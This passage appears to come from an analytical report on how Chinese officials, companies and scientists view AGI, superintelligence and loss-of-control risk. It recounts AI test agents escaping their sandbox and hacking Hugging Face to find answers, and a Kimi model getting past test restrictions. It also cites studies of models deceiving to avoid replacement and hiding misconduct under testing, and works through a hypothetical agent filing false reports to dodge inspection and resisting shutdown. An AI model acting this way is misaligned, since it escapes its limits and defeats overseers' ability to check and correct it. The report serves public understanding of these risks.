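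Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks that Chen was also addressing Washington. American and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI safety before Xi met President Trump later that month. In comments to the *New York Times*, relayed by World Journal, Gao said Chen's article drew a red line against giving up control of China's data or its political security for an international safety agreement. The timing fits his reading, but a simpler explanation is that China's annual cybersecurity week opened the next day, an obvious time for the regulator's journal to print an article on AI security.

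That month Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, took a different tone, urging governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. Chen had written that whoever uses algorithms to sense, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative in war. A government can want both restraint and an advantage, so neither man's statement alone gives a complete picture of China's position.

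### Party journals on machines without minds

The Party's journals explain the leadership's line, but scholars and commentators who write in them have some room to differ. In June 2026 *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal of the Party's main theoretical journal *Qiushi*, invited three scholars to write about AI. Two of their essays in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("As AI grows stronger, what do we need more of?", 2026) show how Marxist ideas shape this debate.

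Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, argues that AI is a tool. Large models, he writes, compress huge amounts of data, extract patterns and use them to make predictions. This imitates intelligent behaviour, but the models have no consciousness, make no value judgements and bear no moral responsibility. In Marxist terms, AI is a new instrument of production, which embodies past human labour and extends human abilities. Yang thinks that people who treat AI as a kind of being are likely to misjudge strategy, whether they panic about machines replacing humans or believe that algorithms can solve everything.

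He therefore advises China to avoid "worship of large models" and judge its progress by how much useful intelligence it gets from each unit of resources. He favours smaller, specialised models that factories can use, and contrasts them with what he sees as a Western habit of piling up computing power. This advice suits a country short of advanced chips, and Yang acknowledges the shortage. But he wants Chinese researchers to lead rather than settle for using other people's inventions. He complains that they are good at improving existing methods but weaker at finding new ones.

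Wang Xiaowei, who wrote the second essay, is more uneasy. He worries that people who confide in chatbots will neglect real relationships, and that people who hand over writing, translation and programming to AI will lose those skills. His deeper concern is how people can remain in charge of their own lives when a machine can take over so many of their abilities. Drawing on Marx, he argues that society should control machines so that capital cannot use them to dominate people. He too wants human control, but over the social effects of AI and the interests behind it.

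Neither argument rules out a loss of control in the framework's sense, because a system does not need consciousness or malice to do something its makers tried to prevent. *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary making this point on 24 July 2026, after an intrusion at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested agents' ability to exploit security flaws. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet directly, but they found a way out, worked out that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who runs to the teacher's office and searches the drawers for the answers.

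Zhong accepts OpenAI's explanation that the agents focused too narrowly on their goal, and finds it worrying. Zhong argues that checking that each of an agent's statements is safe is not enough, because an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a course of action its designers never imagined. To illustrate the danger, Zhong retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which uses up the whole Earth to do it.

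In the commentary, Zhong cites Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, as putting the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent. The commentary also cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction. Yang and Zhong could agree that AI has no mind, but Yang uses the point to calm readers, while Zhong uses it to explain why good intentions are not enough.

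Zhong blames the United States for the incident, saying that it lets the market guide AI and pays too little attention to safety. Zhong also says that the European Union regulates so strictly that it hinders innovation. The argument against the United States is weak, because one intrusion cannot show that a country's whole approach caused it. A month later a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. Zhong adds that refusing to develop AI is never the answer, and ends by repeating several demands from Xi's July speech. The commentary therefore gives Party readers a vivid account of AI escaping its limits, followed by a defence of existing policy.

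The Party press has also printed calls to go slower. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026) carried a *People's Daily* commentator's interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The headline suggests that newspapers are allowed to discuss the subject, but the interview does not represent a decision by the leadership.

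The same caution applies to a *Qiushi* article of about 16 November 2026. A summary on LessWrong, an English-language forum where many people discuss AI risk, presented it as a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The English summary is not enough to establish what the author meant or whether the article signals policy. The Chinese term, 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), is less specific. *Baofa* means an eruption or outbreak, and business writers use it for a boom. "Intelligence explosion" is more usually translated as 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), which uses the ordinary word for an explosion. An author who chose *baofa* might mean AI that rapidly improves itself or only a surge in what AI can do, though a threat to human survival would suggest the former. Whether the article signals policy depends mainly on its author's rank, because *Qiushi* prints speeches by Xi as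 well as essays by scholars.

### Ministries and cities that promote AI

The bodies responsible for industry and science are more hopeful, and they see safety partly as a way to get AI into use. CAICT, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, argues in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that the industry can develop well only if safety is built into the "flywheel" by which new technology and its use drive each other. This is a natural view for the industry ministry, since factory managers are unlikely to trust a production line to a system that nobody can test. The institute concedes that defences for AI are still exploratory and that AI is harder to test than older software.

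Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology, who represented China at an international AI safety summit, went further. In a text that Arcesati discussed in 2024, he predicted that AI, "particularly artificial general intelligence", would merge with biological, physical and digital systems and start a new industrial revolution. The quotation is Arcesati's English translation, and *tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose", but Wu was describing a source of growth in either case.

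City governments have the most immediate interest in growth. One of the two documents that Beijing's city government published in 2023 has *tongyong rengong zhineng* in its title. The other is a plan for 2023 to 2025 to make the capital a source of AI innovation with "global influence". The city wanted its core AI industry to reach 300 billion yuan by 2025, three quarters of the State Council's 2017 target for the whole country.

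That plan reflects both motives. A larger AI industry brings a city jobs and tax revenue, and a reputation for leading in AI helps it attract researchers, companies and money from the central government. Beijing's city government also helps fund Zhu Songchun's general-AI institute. A successful institute would bring the city prestige even if city officials do not share Zhu's beliefs about what general AI requires.

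When many cities reason this way, they may all build the same things. Yang warns in his *Hongqi Wengao* essay of idle resources and of duplicated, low-quality construction. He does not name any city, but local governments could easily cause both problems by subsidising data centres to keep up with one another.

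## Companies: AGI aims, timelines and views of risk

Several of China's leading AI companies name AGI as their goal, which the central leadership has not clearly done. The founders of DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot AI say they are working towards it, and the chief executive of Alibaba wants to go further and build superintelligence. Other executives care more about selling what AI can already do. Hardly any of these founders and executives give a date for AGI, and most say little about catastrophic risks.

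### DeepSeek's case for research before products

Liang Wenfeng made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with computer models. In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview about his new company DeepSeek, he said "We're going to do AGI" and that large language models were probably a step towards it. He thought AGI was one of the hardest things his team could attempt next, and considered that a sufficient reason to try.

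Liang gave a fuller argument in July 2024, in the interview where he called AGI DeepSeek's destination. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates and annotates the interview. He said that a company that wants to sell applications can copy the design of Llama, Meta's open model, and get a product out quickly. A company that wants AGI must get more capability out of limited resources, so it has to study the design itself. Liang estimated that weaker design and training made Chinese models need about twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones, and that learning less from their data doubled the gap again, to fourfold. One of DeepSeek's responses was a new form of attention, the part of a model that relates the words in a text to one another. It needed 5 to 13 per cent of the memory used by the usual design.

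Liang said AGI could take two, five or ten years, but would arrive within our lifetimes. That is a very loose forecast, since it would still hold if AGI arrived in 2050. He said that even his own colleagues did not agree on how to get there. They were betting on three areas: mathematics and code, where a system can check its answers and so teach itself; images and contact with the real world; and language.

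Liang's most detailed account of his plans comes from a leak. In July 2026 a purported transcript of a four-hour online meeting he had held with investors began to circulate in China. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) printed some of the questions and answers in English and noted that Liang had not confirmed them. Two other reports give reason to think the transcript is genuine. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported on 22 May, two months before the leak, that he was telling investors AGI research would come before commerce. Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread. If the transcript were forged, it would have been easier for DeepSeek to deny it.

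In the transcript, Liang says the most important unsolved problem is continual learning. Today's models learn during training, but their parameters usually stay fixed while people use them. An AI system can look up notes on earlier work, but it doesn't get better at a job by doing it, as a new employee would. Liang says nobody in the world has found a method that works, and he gives no date when an investor asks when the breakthrough will come. He calls building general intelligence by hand, from large amounts of labelled data, "tiring and bitter", but expects it to follow easily once models can learn continually.

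This explains why Liang puts products second. If models are going to improve a great deal, a better one will soon overtake any product built around today's. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leak, adds that he thinks products will be trivial to make once truly general intelligence exists. But he told the investors that DeepSeek had to survive as a business. He hoped for a few hundred million dollars of revenue from business customers in 2026, and said that if technical progress stopped, the company could survive by selling access to its models. He didn't expect any model company to make windfall profits, because too many can do the same thing.

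### Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent

Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, founded Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, in 2019 to develop his laboratory's research. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, he compared the development of AI to a child's education, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translated transcript. He said the first large models memorised the world's knowledge and later ones learned to reason. He thinks the next models must combine sight, sound and touch, keep learning from experience, and eventually reflect on themselves. He was "somewhat supportive" of the idea that a model could become self-aware.

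On 11 July 2026 Tang wrote to his employees that Zhipu would put AGI research ahead of short-term sales. He called this the "Touch High" plan and told them "Anything short of the summit is failure", according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, had committed his company to AGI in a letter the day before.

Zhipu's leaders may not all mean the same thing by AGI. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, favours a practical definition in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. He describes a common view that AI is AGI when it performs as well as an average person across a wide range of abilities. A company can measure this and work backwards from it to a research plan. It is also a much lower bar than Tang's self-aware machine, so Zhipu could announce that it had built AGI while most of Tang's programme remained unfinished.

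Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, made a moral argument for pursuing AGI at the same summit as Tang. He quoted one of his company's Kimi models, whose answer was that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that people shouldn't let fear stop progress. Yang therefore acknowledges that people have reasons to be afraid, but thinks the benefits are worth it. The quotation is weak support for his argument because his company trained the model.

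Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, made the most confident prediction, telling the company's annual cloud-computing conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that the real goal was artificial superintelligence. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, described AGI more modestly at the January summit, as solving rare problems for users who have searched everywhere and found nobody who can help. A system could do this often and still not match people at most intellectual work.

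Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, has said less about AGI as a company, but its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, wants to pursue it. At a Tencent event in June 2026, he said that his "personal goal" was a long-term AGI organisation in China, according to NDTV. In Li's (2026) Chinese report for the news site Huanqiu, he instead says "we" and describes an organisation "based on AGI" that would balance basic models, products and frontier research. Yao contrasted this with Silicon Valley, where he said many people expect everyone to be out of work in two years and want to get rich before then. He thinks AI has only just begun. Arguing for patience also suited Tencent, which was answering critics who thought it slow, as Zheng and Liao report in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*.

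| Speaker | Date | Aim | Stated timeline | Definition of AGI | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | July 2024 | AGI | Two, five or ten years; within our lifetimes | | Readers of a Chinese business publication |
| Liang Wenfeng (leaked, unconfirmed) | May 2026 | AGI, through continual learning | | | Investors |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | July 2026 | AGI | | | Employees |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | Undated interview | AGI | | Average human performance across many abilities | An interviewer |
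| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | July 2026 | AGI | | | Employees |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | January 2026 | AGI | | | AI researchers at a summit |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | September 2025 | ASI, with AGI on the way | AGI certain, no date | Human-level general cognitive abilities | Cloud customers and developers |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | June 2026 | A long-term AGI organisation in China | | | Cloud customers and Beijing officials |
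| Robin Li, Baidu | May 2024 | Applications | More than ten years | AI as smart as a human | A technology conference in Paris |
| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | February 2026 | AI agents for businesses | | | Viewers of a state media programme |

### Executives who put applications first

Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, said in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away and that he feared AI was improving too slowly. At a conference in Shanghai two months later, he argued that models are worthless without applications and urged Chinese companies to compete on applications rather than models. AI has improved a lot since then, so his forecast may have changed.

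Kai-Fu Lee runs 01.AI, which set out to build its own large models, and he now emphasises the use of agents in companies. *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (Li, 2026) describes 2026 as "Year Zero" for businesses to put teams of agents to work. This view doesn't depend on any belief about AGI, since a business can profit from today's agents whether or not AGI follows.

The disagreement between Robin Li and Liang depends on how much further models will improve. If they improve slowly, a company that spends years on research will lose customers to rivals with good products, but if they improve quickly, those products won't last. Tang described the second danger at the January summit, saying that a model's maker may notice a valuable application another company has built on it and add the same ability to the model itself.

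Yao also said at the summit that businesses notice improvements in models more than most consumers do. Most people use a chatbot as a better search engine and can't tell that this year's model is stronger at advanced mathematics. He gave the example of an employee with ten tasks a day. A strong model does eight or nine of them correctly, while a weaker one does five or six, and the employee doesn't know which ones, so somebody has to check everything. In his view, businesses will therefore pay much more for the best model. Yao thinks Chinese businesses are less willing to pay than American ones, which weakens the commercial case for frontier research in China.

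### The Beijing discussion of January 2026

Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted the summit, called AGI-Next, on 10 January. DeepSeek did not attend. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked a panel how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

Yao thought the probability "quite high". He reasoned that Chinese engineers quickly replicate anything that someone else has shown to be possible, and often improve on it, as they did with electric vehicles. Lin called it a dangerous question and, when pressed for a number, said that even 20 per cent was very optimistic. Tang and Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gave no odds. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributed an estimate of less than 20 per cent to researchers from several companies, but in the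 transcript only Lin gives the 20 per cent figure.

Tang warned that Chinese companies' success with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, had made people think China was catching up. He said the gap might be widening, because American companies keep their best models closed. Two days earlier, on the day Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong, he had written to staff about making the company a global leader in language models in 2026, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026). He sounded much more confident in that letter than in front of other researchers, though the two statements are compatible, since a company can aim for a lead it doesn't have.

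Lin's pessimism was mostly about computing power. He estimated that American companies have 10 to 100 times as much as Chinese ones, and said that they put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of models. His own team used most of its chips to serve customers. Demand for a Chinese company's current products can therefore slow its research toward AGI. Lin saw some advantage in scarcity, because a team with few chips has to make its software and hardware work well together. But when Alibaba's chip designers asked him in 2021 what models would look like in three years, the time they needed to bring out a chip, he didn't know. Models still had the same basic design three years later, and he wished he had pushed the designers harder.

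Yao thought that attitudes to risk might matter more than chips. He said Chinese teams expect to master a method within months once someone proves it works, but few people want to work on long-term memory or continual learning because nobody knows whether these can be done. He named OpenAI as the company most likely to find the next major approach to AI. Lin agreed that wealthy Americans are more willing to fund dangerous or unproven ideas, citing early electric cars, which many of them were willing to invest in despite leaking roofs and even fatal accidents. Tang and Lin both saw younger Chinese researchers as more willing to take risks.

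The panel's odds are about which country will lead, not when AGI will come. Someone could expect AGI within three years and still give China a 20 per cent chance, because they thought an American company would probably get there first. The speakers differed on the pace of progress. Tang was sure a major new approach would emerge in 2026, partly because universities now had enough chips to take part. Lin expected memory to need at least another year, and thought progress was steady even though people experienced it as a series of shocks.

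### AI that helps to build the next model

DeepSeek and Zhipu both plan to use AI to develop better AI faster. In the leaked transcript, Liang says the next model should above all be useful to DeepSeek's own staff, who would use it to speed up work on its successor, which would help them more. He calls this the fastest route to AGI. For now, he says, the AI works only alongside people.

The time people spend preparing data seems to limit how quickly DeepSeek can develop new models. Liang said that about half of its core researchers were busy labelling data. For example, if each new model shortened the development of the next by a quarter, a model that took twelve months would lead to one that took nine, and then to one that took less than seven. But if people still had to spend six months preparing data for each model, the cycle could never fall below six months, however good the models became.

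Continual learning and recursive improvement are different, though an investor at the meeting used the terms interchangeably. A customer-service model could learn from every call without helping to build a better model. Liang connected the two in his answer, saying he wants to solve continual learning first so that it speeds up DeepSeek's research. When asked whether AGI would have a critical point, he said no, but added that progress could become "non-linear" as AI accelerated AI research. This is the closest any of these founders comes to describing an intelligence explosion, although he does not say how fast the acceleration would be.

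Tang's letter of July 2026 sets four technical priorities for Zhipu: long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance", according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). "Fully self-training" could mean that a model writes its own exercises and marks its own answers, or that it designs and runs the whole training of its successor. The letter does not report that Zhipu has achieved either. Tang's talk in January supports the first meaning, because he described a machine that learns what to do better by continually criticising its own work. Mint (2026), in an article from the *Wall Street Journal*, described the plan more strongly, saying that Zhipu would spend two years on systems that can improve themselves.

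Yao thinks that a form of self-improvement has already begun, though he called the change gradual. At the January summit he said that Anthropic's Claude had written 95 per cent of the code for its own project. He also mentioned Cursor, a maker of programming tools that retrains its models every few hours on what users have just done. He uses "autonomous learning" to cover everything from a chatbot that adapts to its user to a system that learns a new science from nothing, and his examples are near the easy end of this range. Even if an AI system writes most of the code for a project, a person may still decide which experiments to run.

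Yao also asked how anyone would recognise a system that had learned to improve itself. It might make large profits by trading, or solve a scientific problem that had defeated people. Researchers had known that success with models that reason step by step would show up as a jump in mathematics test scores, but they had no equivalent sign for self-learning. Lin said slow feedback was a practical limit, because an agent that designs drugs has to wait for somebody to run the experiment, while one that writes software gets an answer from a computer at once. He hoped that AI would one day direct robots in the laboratory.

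### What they expect beyond AGI

In his speech, Wu presented superintelligence as the goal of Alibaba's work. He called AGI a beginning, and described a later stage in which AI improves itself and surpasses people. Some observers think that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, but the speech shows that the head of one of the largest believes in both.

The other executives are less clear. When an investor asked Liang whether human knowledge sets a ceiling for AI, he said AI could go beyond it, as when DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move in Go that no person had thought of. But he said only that AI would surpass people "within a certain range", and that it might have limits nobody can see yet. In January, Tang used the word "superintelligence" for a system that stores more than a person, writes more complex programs, searches faster and would "perhaps" exceed people in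 certain areas. That is much weaker than the usual meaning of ASI, since computers have exceeded people in certain areas for decades. Yao recalled that in 2022 and 2023 he opened his talks with a slide about ASI, on which he called autonomous learning its most important feature.

These executives rarely treat superintelligence as a single event that would settle the contest between countries or put humanity at risk. Wu described it as a source of benefits. Liang expects a gradual process in which several companies end up with similar models and modest profits.

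### Catastrophe as a distant concern

Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2026 that an existential threat from AI seemed a distant concern, according to Mint. They said their models were still months or more behind American ones. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, gave the newspaper two explanations: people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because they work with more advanced systems, and Chinese researchers do not have the same habit of studying how their work affects society.

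If Chinese engineers are calm because their models are weaker, they should become more worried as the models catch up, but better models alone may not change their minds if they are calm because nobody expects them to think about such matters. Zhipu offers some evidence that worry grows as models improve. In July 2026 Tang made safety one of his four priorities and singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it reaches a decision. The next month Zhipu said that it had matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding security flaws.

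DeepSeek has shown little sign of concern about the dangers of AGI. ChinaTalk's translators noted in 2024 that the company's mission statement promised to unravel the mystery of AGI "with curiosity" and did not mention safety. ChinaTalk also found that the dangers never came up in the leaked four-hour investor meeting. This omission is weak evidence, since a founder has little reason to frighten potential investors, but either Liang or the investors could have raised the subject.

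Outsiders also say Chinese engineers believe they can be "fast followers" on safety. On this view, American laboratories will reach dangerous capabilities first, so they will also have to find the safety methods first, and Chinese companies can then copy them. None of the founders and executives quoted here has made this argument, but it would fit Yao's account of Chinese research. If Chinese teams can master any proven method within months, they might expect to do the same with a proven way of controlling AI.

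The belief has several weak points. American companies may keep their safety methods secret, as they do with their best models. A method that works on one company's model may fail on a model with a different design. A company that is only a few months behind has only those months to learn, test and adopt the method, so the argument weakens as Chinese companies catch up. Following the American laboratories also gives no protection if they fail.

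### Safety promises and published safeguards

Chinese companies have signed both international and domestic safety commitments, all of them voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments on testing, security and transparency.

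A second article in Mint summarises what three companies say about their safeguards. DeepSeek says it carries out safety assessments during model development, along with red-team testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It advises users of agents to restrict the agents' permissions and have a person approve important operations. Alibaba has published principles on reliability, privacy and human oversight, and Tencent has a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations. Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons.

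Most of these measures deal with misuse and with agents that make mistakes at work. They are useful, but a principle of human oversight doesn't specify when engineers should stop training a model. DeepSeek also cannot make users follow its advice about agents, because anyone can download and alter its open-weight models. Outside testers have found that some Chinese models are highly capable for open-weight systems and sometimes deceive users or try to get round restrictions. These testers include CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, and the researchers whose experiments Mint describes.

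Tang's plan may go further, as his "extreme safety governance" would include spending billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article published by Mint. That would be a very large sum for Zhipu, which raised about US$4 billion from investors two days after the letter. A budget that lists this work separately from Zhipu's other research would show whether the company intends to spend that much.

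### Money, products and hiring as evidence of belief

Tang and Yan published their ambitions in letters a day apart, as both companies were raising new money and a ban on the sale of some early investors' shares was ending, according to a report carried by Webull, an investment platform. Taibo's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026) reported that Zhipu completed the sale of 19.78 million new shares for HK$31.4 billion on 13 July. The timing was convenient, but it doesn't show that Tang and Yan were insincere, because a founder who really wanted to build AGI would also need the money.

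Zhipu's accounts are better evidence of its aims than its letters. In the first half of 2025 it spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development, including 1.15 billion on computing power, according to the brokerage GF Securities. That was more than eight times its revenue of 190 million. A company that wanted quick profits would not spend this much, but the spending doesn't show that Zhipu is pursuing AGI, because a leading commercial model would need much the same chips. More than 80 per cent of Zhipu's revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems, which is an ordinary software business. The local government also benefits from describing the company in grander terms, and the Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) presents Zhipu as the world's first listed company centred on AGI.

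Liang has the strongest claim to being sincere about AGI. He told an interviewer in 2023, when DeepSeek was almost unknown, that he would build it, and he has since said the same to very different audiences. According to The Low Down, he supplied 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in May 2026 from his own money. His product choices are also consistent with this aim. The leaked minutes show that DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products in 2025 because its staff put little effort into them, and kept them only because users were loyal. He lets researchers spend at least half their time on their own projects. But his investment also keeps him in control of a valuable company, so he could expect to profit even if AGI never came.

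Alibaba has an interest in Wu's prediction because it rents out computing power, and customers who believe that superintelligence is coming will want more computing power. Wu may well believe his prediction, but he made it at an event where Alibaba sells cloud services.

Talk of AGI also helps companies recruit. In 2024 Liang said the best people are drawn to the hardest problems, and that he hired for passion and curiosity, mostly among recent graduates of Chinese universities. Larger companies have hired researchers from abroad, including Yao. Hao Zhou left Google DeepMind to work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Wu Yonghui left it to lead research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

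Tencent gave its new chief scientist, Yao, real authority. He works in the chief executive's office and reports directly to the company's president, according to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). He has since led the design of Tencent's Hunyuan model, which he and a colleague discussed at a June event recorded in Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI*. But he also argued there for small, cheap models that reliably handle everyday tasks, and his colleague announced office tools for Tencent's cloud customers. If Tencent does create the organisation Yao wants, its commitment to AGI will be easiest to judge by how much computing power he can use for research not tied to a product.

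## Researchers who warn of losing control of AI

Some of China's most senior AI scientists think people could permanently lose control of a very capable AI, with catastrophic results. The five mentioned most often all hold posts in institutions that the state runs or supports.

Andrew Yao (姚期智), dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Ya-Qin Zhang (张亚勤), a former president of Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Xue Lan (薛澜) directs a Tsinghua institute on the international governance of AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council. Zeng Yi (曾毅) works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, and heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. Zhou Bowen (周伯文) directs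 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre.

None of the five can make rules that bind companies, and their ties to the government vary. Xue has the closest, through a role at the State Council, while Ya-Qin Zhang comes from industry. Yao, Xue and Zeng help to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence.

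### Losing control without malice or consciousness

These researchers argue that an AI system may learn a goal slightly different from the one its developers meant, because developers reward it for reaching a goal but can't specify everything else they care about. A capable system then works out which actions lead to its goal. For almost any goal, it helps to keep running, keep its permissions and have more computing power. Being switched off or given a different goal would make the system less likely to achieve its current one, so a system that compares plans by their results will rank plans in which nobody intervenes above those in which somebody does.

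Suppose an agent runs a warehouse and its score is the number of orders it sends out on time. Left alone, it would send 1,000 this week, but only about 850 if the manager stops it for a day to inspect its work. An agent that counts only orders will prefer any plan that avoids the inspection, such as filing a false report that everything has been checked. It needn't resent the manager or be self-aware to do this. The manager can deduct points for false reports, but would also have to anticipate every other way of avoiding an inspection, and a more capable agent would find more of them.

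In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why is the world paying attention to superintelligence?"), a dialogue that the *People's Daily* printed in January 2026, Zeng says that if a superintelligence's goals differ even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. He also says that the internet is full of people behaving badly, and that a system trained on it will inevitably learn from them. He expects today's main method of teaching values, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the highly rated ones, to fail. People can't give useful ratings to answers they don't understand, and Zeng thinks much of what a superintelligence thinks and does would be beyond human understanding.

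Deception makes the problem harder, because people correct a system only when they notice something wrong. According to MIRI, Yao warned in 2025 that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. Zeng says this is already happening, citing research in which leading language models used deception to avoid replacement and concealed misconduct when they recognised that they were being tested. Such experiments show that models can deceive in situations researchers have arranged, but not how often they would in ordinary use. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is better evidence of systems evading limits, because OpenAI had not set out to see whether its agents would escape.

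Even so, people stopped those agents. The argument is least certain in its last step, from systems that misbehave to systems that nobody can stop. That step requires an AI that can act faster than people notice or spread further than they can reach. The scientists treat this as a serious possibility but do not claim to have shown that it will happen.

### Consciousness, understanding and the pace of safety

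Zeng gives consciousness a larger role than the argument needs. He describes AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence, and superintelligence as something close to a living being, with its own consciousness. He therefore wants superintelligence to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism for itself, since rules imposed from outside may not hold. But if models behave well when they notice a test, as his own evidence suggests, people would struggle to tell an altruistic superintelligence from one imitating altruism.

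Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, and six colleagues use "consciousness" in two ways in a 2021 paper, which Logogram examines in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in an English-language newsletter. In one place they use the word for a human-like ability to learn how to learn, which they want AGI to have. Elsewhere they treat consciousness as a source of danger, because a conscious machine might evade control.

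The scientists also disagree about how intelligent today's models are. Zeng calls AGI a tool, which implies that a model could match people at many tasks without understanding any of them. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research at Tsinghua, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that nobody could reliably predict or explain what neural networks do, which is a weaker claim than that machines might take over. Huang was more impressed, and said in 2023 that AI already surpassed people in some narrow ways, such as the breadth of its general knowledge. A person can doubt that models understand anything and still fear losing control of them, since the warehouse agent could avoid an inspection whether or not it understood what inspections were for.

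They also disagree about a more practical question, whether safety can keep up with capability. Zhou thinks it can if laboratories work at it. Under his "AI-45° Law", a laboratory should match every gain in capability with an equal gain in safety, so that its progress follows the diagonal on a graph of the two. This gives laboratories a reason to shift effort from capability to safety, but they can't tell whether they are on the diagonal because the two have no common unit. Logogram credits Zhou's laboratory with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. It also notes that several of the safety techniques in his plan are still research goals, and that a model his laboratory presented as safe by design seems to have had fairly standard training.

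Zhang Bo thinks a machine needs some freedom and initiative to be intelligent, and that this reduces people's control over it. Huang signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but he later said that the answer to a sharper spear was a stronger shield. The evidence so far does not support Zhou's hope. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that its own monitoring of leading models showed safeguards against misuse improving but safety against loss of control stagnating.

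### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang joined the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, to start the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The participants have met five times and issued a joint statement each time.

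The names below for the Oxford meeting come from CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), and those for the London meeting come from Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The names for the other three meetings come from the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

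| Meeting | Main demands | Signed, of the five | Other Chinese signatories include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Register powerful models; shut down any system that crosses a red line; spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng | HongJiang Zhang (Beijing Academy of AI) |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines, described below | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue, Zeng | Fu Ying (former vice foreign minister), Huang Tiejun, Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance) |
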